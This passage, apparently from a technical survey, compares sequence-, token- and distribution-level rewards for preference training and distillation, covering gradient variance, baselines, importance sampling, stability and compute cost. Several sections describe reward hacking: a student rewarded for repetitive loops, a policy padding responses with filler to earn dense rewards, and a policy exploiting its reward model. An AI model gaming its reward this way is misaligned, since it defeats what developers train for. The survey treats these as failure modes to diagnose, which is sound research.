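The distribution-level signal beats the sampled-token signal by 5.3 points without masking but only 0.8 with it. Most of its advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from being less affected by mismatched special tokens. The benchmarks are also noisy. The masked sampled-token run solved five more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than the unmasked one, which accounts for 3.3 points of its 4.3-point improvement.

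*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) found a small but consistent benefit from distilling over the full vocabulary instead of sampled tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the two reported scores rose from 82.1 and 57.3 to 84.1 and 60.0, but full-vocabulary distillation used more memory at its peak. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* repeated its experiments with sampled tokens and found the same patterns in forgetting and weight updates as with the full vocabulary.

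Most of the vocabulary probably contributes little. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the tokens on both models' top-k lists held 97–99% of the probability, and training only on those shared tokens worked as well as training on the student's whole top-k list. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the student's 16 most probable tokens. A distribution-level reward can thus be useful while covering far fewer than K tokens, as long as they include the token the student should learn to write.

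### When the teacher's values are wrong

DPO training directly constrains only a few of the values that the teacher supplies. The DPO loss contains the probabilities of the tokens in the two compared responses. At a given prefix, it usually includes only one token, or two where the responses diverge. The log ratios of the other tokens depend on how the network generalises. A distribution-level reward therefore provides K numbers in one pass, but the preference data may have had almost no influence on most of them. The log ratios of rare tokens are the most doubtful because noise can easily dominate them.

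The teacher can also be wrong about the text as a whole. Fu and colleagues show a student repeating itself in a loop while the teacher kept assigning high probability to the repeated tokens. Once a passage has repeated several times, another repetition is likely, so the student receives a high reward for a useless response. In their runs, the gaps between the two models' log-probabilities varied more later in the response. Li and colleagues likewise found that the reward's quality declined further into the response. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats the teacher as a reward model whose reliability has to be checked on text that the student generated.

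A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a useful teacher. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled it towards its own earlier version, which removed the improvement, as expected. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell back to almost the same level. The larger teacher's token probabilities evidently reflected patterns common to its family, and the student learned those patterns. Subtracting a reference teacher, as ADPA does, should help, because patterns that both teachers share cancel in the log ratio. But the log ratio would emphasise any bad patterns that the teacher learned from preference training itself.

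### Different vocabularies and labels already spent

The ADPA loss sums over tokens, so the teacher and student must use the same vocabulary. Suppose the teacher writes "Sydney" as one token and the student writes "Syd" and then "ney". The teacher's probability for "Sydney" covers both of the student's tokens, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. *SimpleOPD* (2026) therefore uses only the positions where both models have the same text so far and their next tokens cover the same characters.

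*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) instead groups tokens into the smallest chunks whose boundaries match in both tokenizers, which here would be the whole word. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds similar groups and separates one-to-one matches from the rest. For preference training, each chunk could receive the log ratio between the two teachers, since they share a vocabulary. This would score the text the student wrote but not the tokens it could have written instead, so the reward would no longer be distribution-level. *CTPD* (2026) addresses how to transfer preferences between models with different tokenizers and notes that earlier work had paid little attention to this case.

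ADPA still needs human comparisons, because its DPO teacher learns from them. Training one student this way takes as many labels as training it directly with DPO. Later students can reuse the teacher without new comparisons, as long as their prompts resemble those the teacher learned from. A developer could also use a teacher trained by someone else, but would need access to its token probabilities and a copy of the teacher from before preference training.

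## Gradient noise, stability and cost of a training run

Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small steps. Each step samples responses from the model and uses their rewards to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters. A finer-grained reward can make that estimate less noisy, so that each step needs fewer responses.

### The gradient at one prefix

Ignoring the KL penalty for simplicity, the goal is to maximise the average reward J = E[R(x,y)]. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so

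$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples responses and averages the expression in brackets. At a single prefix s, the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to token k's logit is 1[a=k] − π(k|s), where 1[a=k] is 1 if the sampled token a is k and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and advantages (−0.1, 0.3, 0.1). These are advantages under the current policy, so their average under π is zero. With a distribution-level reward, the learner can sum over the vocabulary:

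$$g_k=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{Adv}(a)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k]-\pi_k\big)=\pi_k\,\mathrm{Adv}(k).$$

For the second token's logit, the exact gradient is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

With a token-level reward, the learner samples one token and sees only that token's advantage. Its estimate for the second logit depends on which token it draws:

| Token drawn | Probability | Advantage | 1[a=2] − 0.2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
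| First | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

The estimates average 0.06, as they should, with a variance of 0.0082 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

A sequence-level reward also includes the contributions of all the other tokens. If there are 100 of them, with independent advantages that have the same variance of 0.026, their sum has a variance of 2.6. This sum doesn't change the average estimate, but it is multiplied by the factor 1[a=2] − 0.2, which has a variance of 0.16. It therefore adds 2.6 × 0.16 = 0.416 to the variance of the estimate and raises the standard deviation to 0.65.

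Averaging N samples divides the variance by N. To bring the standard error down to 0.03, half the size of the gradient, the learner needs 10 samples with the token-level reward and 472 with the sequence-level one. The number depends on the response length as follows:

| Other tokens in the response | Standard deviation | Samples for a standard error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (token-level reward) | 0.09 | 10 |
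| 20 | 0.30 | 102 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 472 |
| 300 | 1.12 | 1,396 |

The variance and the number of samples needed both grow linearly with response length. The growth is not exponential because the learner is estimating a direction for improvement instead of searching for one hidden response among K^n possible responses.

This pattern does not require independence. A token's advantage under the current policy averages zero whatever came before it, so the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the total reward. Keeping the total within a fixed range therefore does not remove the problem, because the signal from each token shrinks as the response gets longer while the noise stays the same. For example, a pass/fail reward with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25 at any length, but over 300 tokens the typical advantage is only about 0.03.

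The figure of 472 responses applies to one logit at one prefix. A run does not need that many for every prefix, because a real batch contains many prompts and prefixes that all update the same network weights.

Summing over the vocabulary removes only the noise from sampling the token. The gradient still varies with the prefixes, which come from sampled responses. Suppose the exact gradient for a shared weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prefixes, or a variance of 0.04. Sampling one token at each prefix raises the variance to about 0.048, so the full sum reduces the number of prefixes needed by only 17%. The full sum also doesn't correct errors in the advantages. If a teacher overrates the second token by 0.1, the computed gradient is 0.076 instead of 0.06, however many prefixes the learner averages over.

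### Baselines and learned critics

Sequence-level training can remove part of the noise without finer labels by subtracting an amount, called a baseline, from every reward. Suppose every reward in the 100-token example were higher by 5. The exact gradient would not change, because no response would have become better relative to another. But the sampled estimates would be multiplied by much larger numbers, and the learner would need 5,316 samples instead of 472. Subtracting a baseline of 5 would bring the number back to 472.

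Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain this by writing the gradient as a covariance,

$$\nabla J=\mathrm{Cov}\big(R(x,y),\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big),$$

which adding a constant to R does not change. A common way to choose the baseline is to sample several responses to each prompt and subtract from each reward the average of the others. This is the leave-one-out method, RLOO. Subtracting the average of the whole group, as some versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) do, gives the same estimate multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the first response gets 1 under RLOO and 0.75 under the group mean. By their variance formula, estimating the baseline from the group costs about 14% more variance in the 100-token example when G = 8, and about 7% when G = 16.

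The baseline with the lowest variance gives more weight to responses with large gradients, so it can differ from the average reward. For the second logit in the example, it is 0.225 instead of 0. Switching to this baseline cuts the variance from 0.0082 to 0.0001 with the token-level reward, but by only 2% with the sequence-level reward, because almost all of the noise there comes from the other tokens. Han and Hu expect larger gains in language models, where longer responses have larger gradients and often higher rewards.

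A learned critic reduces noise further by predicting the final reward from each prefix. Subtracting this prediction, V(s_t), from the reward removes the noise from tokens before position t, since the prefix already contains them. If the critic is exact and half of the 100 other tokens come before position t, the number of samples needed falls from 472 to 241. The change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next can also serve as a token's reward, which turns sequence-level labels into token-level rewards. With an exact critic, this change is the advantage, and 10 samples are enough. PPO's usual method, generalised advantage estimation, blends these two approaches.

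However, an inaccurate critic can bias the blended estimate. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without discounting, this bias is at most twice the critic's largest error. An error of 0.1 could therefore shift an advantage by up to 0.2, enough to reverse the sign of two of the three advantages in the example. A wrong critic adds noise but no bias if it is used only as a baseline for the full reward. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, avoid critics because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones in a general and scalable way.

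Hu and colleagues also compare the theoretical guarantees for each combination. For single-turn responses, PPO converges to the best policy if the critic is exact, and RLOO converges without a critic if future rewards are not discounted. GRPO has no such guarantee. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, which differs from the true one by V(s_t) − V(x). This difference cancels in the plain policy gradient but not after PPO-style clipping. These results apply to idealised algorithms, and GRPO often works in practice.

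### Information gained per response

Scoring 300 tokens in a response doesn't necessarily provide 300 times as much information as scoring the whole response once. One way to compare the rewards is to divide the squared gradient by the variance of a single estimate. In the example, this ratio is 0.44 for the token-level reward and 0.0085 for the sequence-level reward, so one token-scored response is worth about 51 sequence-scored ones for estimating this logit's gradient. The advantage is about 150-fold with 300 other tokens and 11-fold with 20.

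This calculation treats the token scores as exact. Each human comparison gives at most one bit about people's preferences, so 7,000 comparisons give at most 7,000 bits, however many log ratios a teacher trained on them produces. Finer rewards can help a student learn faster from a fixed set of labels, but they add no information about preferences that the labels left undetermined.

A sequence-level score also gives less information when its result is predictable. If the policy passes a test half the time, one pass/fail result gives one bit. If it passes 1% of the time, a result gives 0.08 bits on average. When all the responses to a prompt receive the same score, a method that subtracts the group average gets no training signal from them.

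### Reward variance

Gradient noise is the variation between estimates of the same gradient. Reward variance is the variation between the rewards of different responses to one prompt, and more of it usually helps training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

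This follows from the covariance formula, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the three-token example, the standard deviations are 0.16 for the advantages and 0.4 for the factor 1[a=2] − π₂, which limits the gradient to 0.064. If the rewards were ten times closer together, the limit would be ten times lower. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient cannot recover quickly during training. The time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

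To test how reward variance affects the speed of learning, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO, separately with each of seven rewards normalised to the same scale. A high-quality reward model served as the judge in place of humans, and its own scores were one of the seven rewards. Another reward ranked responses exactly as the judge did but compressed the scores, giving a variance of 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward than with a reward model whose variance was 0.63, even though that model agreed with the judge on only 66% of pairs sampled from the starting policy. Across the six rewards other than the judge's own scores, the gain in the judge's score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

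Six rewards are too few to give these correlations much weight, particularly since the researchers built one of the rewards to be accurate and slow. The correlations also cover only the early part of training. When training ran longer, the judge's score levelled off sooner with less accurate reward models, and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the policies the judge scored highest. A developer therefore needs a reward model with both accuracy and variance, measured on responses from the policy being trained.

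Splitting a response's total reward among its tokens does not change the variance of that total across responses, so it can't help when the rewards barely differ. It leaves the exact gradient the same and changes only the noise in its estimates. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation would make the gradient steps larger, but it would also magnify the reward model's errors on groups of nearly equal responses.

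### Sequence-level and token-level updates

The unit that receives the reward need not be the unit used in the update. When the responses are sampled from the current policy, REINFORCE gives the same gradient whether it multiplies the reward by the log-probability of the whole response or by each token's log-probability and sums the results. The two gradients differ when the responses come from a slightly different policy.

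The policy being trained differs from the one that generated the text for two reasons. Developers often split a large batch of responses into several updates, so the policy has already changed when the later updates begin. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each gradient by the text's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

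The importance ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the product for 300 tokens is about 20, and if every ratio is 0.99, the product is about 0.05. A few responses can then dominate the batch. Correcting each token separately avoids these extremes but doesn't correct for the prefixes having come from the old policy. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the bias of token-level ratios and the high variance of whole-response ratios.

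Zheng and colleagues show that the token-level correction approximates the whole-response correction when the policies are close. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t, the product of the ratios is roughly 1 + Σδ_t. For 300 tokens with δ_t = 0.001, the product is 1.35 and the approximation gives 1.30. With δ_t = 0.01, the approximation fails, giving 4 when the product is 20.

The researchers tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, using pass/fail rewards for mathematics problems. When each batch was used for a single update, the plain policy gradient with token-level ratios was the most stable and scored highest. Without the correction for the difference between generation and training software, the run soon collapsed. When batches were split into several updates, stable training required both clipping, which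 ignores tokens whose ratios have moved too far, and a technique that makes the trainer reuse recorded choices of sub-networks. Once training was stable, the set-ups reached similar peak scores. The researchers deliberately used low numerical precision for generation, so the correction may matter less in other systems.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) (GSPO) instead matches the update to the reward by giving each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clipping whole responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two reasons for this method: token ratios can be erratic in long responses, and the correction should match the unit of the reward. However, the geometric mean isn't the exact correction either. If one token in a 300-token response has a ratio of 2 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the exact ratio for the response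 is 2, but GSPO uses 1.002.

Clipping can introduce another bias. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and every token earns a reward of 1. Without clipping, the average gradient for the second token's logit is zero. Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 makes it −0.12, although no token is better than any other. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's average reward does not fully correct this for token-level ratios. They analyse score centering, a remedy from Marek and Ryabinin (2026) that subtracts the average weighted gradient at each prefix. The learner can compute this average by summing over the vocabulary. This requires the model's probabilities for every token but no token-level rewards, so the method also works with sequence-level rewards.

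Some evidence supports larger update units in conversations with several turns. Hu and colleagues' method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as a unit and updates the last turn first. On two benchmarks of tool use, it scored 43–55% higher than existing algorithms with one 14-billion-parameter model and 24–42% higher with another. The method changes the order of updates as well as their unit, and the tasks do not involve human preferences, so the gains are weak evidence about single responses.

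### Do finer rewards make training more stable?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that finer rewards are not always more stable, because when labels apply to whole responses, dividing them very finely can magnify the reward model's errors. Their method first divides the response's reward among its sentences by deleting up to three words from each sentence, one at a time, and measuring how much the reward model's score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits that prevent any token from dominating.

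Gemma-2-9B was trained with PPO on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with three random seeds per variant. The table shows the average change in the PPO objective between logged steps (lower means smoother training) and the KL divergence from the reference policy late in the run.

| Reward | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 |
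|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

Early in training, the objective changed about an eleventh as much with the full method as with whole-response rewards. Late in training, it changed only about a third less. Chen and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude in both periods, but their own figures support this only for the early one. The reported spreads are also wide. Early in training, the change was 0.0113 ± 0.034 with whole-response rewards and 0.0010 ± 0.013 with the full method, so a few unusual steps could account for much of the difference.

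Which reward appears to train most smoothly also depends on the measure. Late in the run, the policy stayed closest to the reference with whole-response rewards and drifted furthest with token-only rewards. In separate tests with higher learning rates, it again drifted fastest with token-only rewards, and usually least with whole-response and sentence rewards. In one run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the policies trained with two earlier token-level methods drifted steadily while their training reward fell below zero. A single run can't show how often this happens, but one would expect this kind of failure from noisy token scores and large steps.

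GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's responses 53% of the time and those from whole-response training 36.5% of the time, with the rest tied. The method therefore improved quality as well as smoothness in this set-up. Its margin over token-only rewards was smaller, about 49% to 42%.

Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument that early tokens have noisier advantages is weaker. It relies on the discounted final reward contributing γ^(2(T−t)) times its variance, where γ is the discount factor and T − t is the number of tokens until the end. But this factor is the same for every token when γ = 1, and smaller for early tokens when γ is below 1. Early tokens do have noisier advantages when the learner has an accurate critic, because more of the response is still to come. Chen and colleagues also note that long responses produce larger gradients. Dividing by length would remove this effect, but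 Zheng and colleagues found that it lowered performance, even though training stayed stable.

These results are compatible with the RTO experiment, in which delivering the same total reward earlier improved PPO. Earlier rewards reduce the noise from unrelated tokens, but inaccurate token scores add errors. Which effect is larger depends on the quality of the scores, the response length and the learning rate.

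### The case for keeping sequence-level rewards

A sequence-level reward has fewer parts that can go wrong. The developer needs one score for each response, and RLOO doesn't require training a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this approach simple and scalable but says it doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit to tokens. A larger batch reduces the remaining noise without changing the goal of training.

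Dense rewards can change what the model is trained to do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the token-level scorer also gives 0.02 to each token of polite filler. Sixty tokens of filler then earn 1.2, more than the correct answer, and a model trained for long enough will probably learn to produce filler. Rewards that add up independent token scores have this problem, but rewards that only redistribute a fixed total, such as potential-based shaping, do not. A developer may not notice the problem because each score looks small and reasonable.

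Sequence-level rewards can also be exploited if the reward model is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a bad score among sentences and tokens only passes on the mistake. But it is much easier for a person to read a response and judge whether its total score makes sense than to check 300 token scores, so the total is worth monitoring even when training uses a finer reward.

### Warning signs during a run

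No single metric shows that a run is healthy. Zheng and colleagues track the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its next-token choices are, and the KL divergence between the generation and training software. In their runs, a sharp fall in entropy accompanied a collapse. One technique reduced the divergence without improving the scores, so a low divergence did not guarantee good results.

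| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy suddenly falls | the policy is concentrating on a few responses, or the importance ratios are wrong | read samples and compare the two sets of token probabilities |
| The divergence between generation and training software jumps | a numerical mismatch or different choices of sub-networks | recompute the same responses in both systems |
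| KL from the reference rises while reward falls | steps are too large or token scores too noisy | lower the learning rate and test whole-response or sentence rewards |
| Training reward rises while a separate judge's score falls | the policy is exploiting the reward model | collect new comparisons on current responses |
| Most responses to a prompt get the same reward | low reward variance | change the prompts, starting policy or reward model |
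| Responses grow longer, or repeat themselves, as token rewards add up | the dense reward pays for extra tokens | compare total rewards at similar lengths |

The fourth sign requires a judge that is not used in training. Without one, the curve for a run that exploits its reward model can look the same as that for a successful run.

### A budget for 7,000 responses

Suppose a developer trains a student on 7,000 responses of 300 tokens each, or 2.1 million tokens. A sequence-level reward requires 7,000 scores, and a token-level reward requires 2.1 million. For a distribution-level reward, storing the 50 most probable tokens at each position, as Gao and colleagues do, takes 105 million values, or 420 megabytes at two bytes for each value and two for each token's identity. Storing the full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take 67.2 billion values, or 134 gigabytes.

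Sequence-level, token-level and distribution-level rewards can all use the same human labels. At one minute each, 7,000 comparisons would take 117 hours. Labelling every token by hand at one second each would take 583 hours, and labelling 20-token sentences at five seconds each would take 146 hours. The times per label are assumptions, and finer-grained labels may need expert labellers.

A common approximation is that running a model takes two operations per parameter per token and training it takes six. The table below assumes a student with 1.8 billion parameters, scoring models with 7 billion, and 7,000 preference pairs for training the scoring model. It leaves out the computation for prompts, supervised fine-tuning and any critic. Entries are in units of 10¹⁵ operations and are rounded separately.

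| Work | Sequence-level | Token-level | Distribution-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reward model or DPO teacher | 176 | 235 | 235 |
| Generate the responses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run the scoring models over them | 29 | 59 | 59 |
| Train the student on them once | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 236 | 324 | 324 |

Token-level and distribution-level rewards take the same amount of compute because both use the same pass through each of the two teachers. They differ in how much storage they need and in what the student's training uses. Generation probably takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the student has to generate tokens one at a time, while the teachers can process a finished response in parallel.

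With these figures, the finer rewards cost about 37% more for the same number of responses. They cost less overall if the sequence-level run would need more than about 2.5 times as many responses to reach the same quality. RTO's roughly eightfold data saving over PPO would be well above that threshold if it carried over to this setting. If all the scoring models already exist, the totals fall to about 60 for the sequence-level run and 89 for the finer rewards, and the threshold falls to 1.5.

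Online reinforcement learning usually needs many more than 7,000 responses. Zheng and colleagues used 1,024 for each update, so 7,000 would last for about seven updates. Each of their updates took five to six GPU hours, though with a much larger model and a limit of more than 32,000 tokens per response. The method for dividing the reward can also add computing time. On a single A100 GPU, Chen and colleagues' sentence-and-token method took 21.2 seconds per step, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO, or 5.9 hours instead of 3.2 over 1,000 steps. Most of the extra time is spent on the reward model scoring versions of the responses with deleted words.

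### Choosing a reward

A developer can choose in this order:

1. Sample 8 to 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the available reward. If most prompts have nearly equal scores, or the scores disagree with human judgements, fix the reward model, the prompts or the starting policy first. A finer division of the same reward won't help.
2. Look at the labels. If they are only comparisons of whole responses, train with DPO or a sequence-level reward as a reference point. If people or an automatic checker can label individual steps reliably, use those labels, especially where one wrong step ruins the answer.
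3. Look for a teacher. A distribution-level reward is a good candidate if the student is small and there is a preference-trained teacher with the same vocabulary, along with a copy from before its preference training. Check first that the log ratio between the two prefers the better response in held-out pairs. If the vocabularies differ, use scores for matching pieces of text.
4. Consider the response length. For answers of around 20 tokens, a group baseline and a larger batch may be enough. For answers of several hundred tokens, measure the noise by computing the gradient on two halves of a batch. If the two gradients point in very different directions, try a larger batch, then sentence, segment or token rewards that keep the same total.
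5. Run the sequence-level version and the finer one with the same total computation, including the cost of training any teacher. Compare them with a judge that neither used for training, at similar response lengths and with more than one random seed. If the results are close, keep the sequence-level reward.
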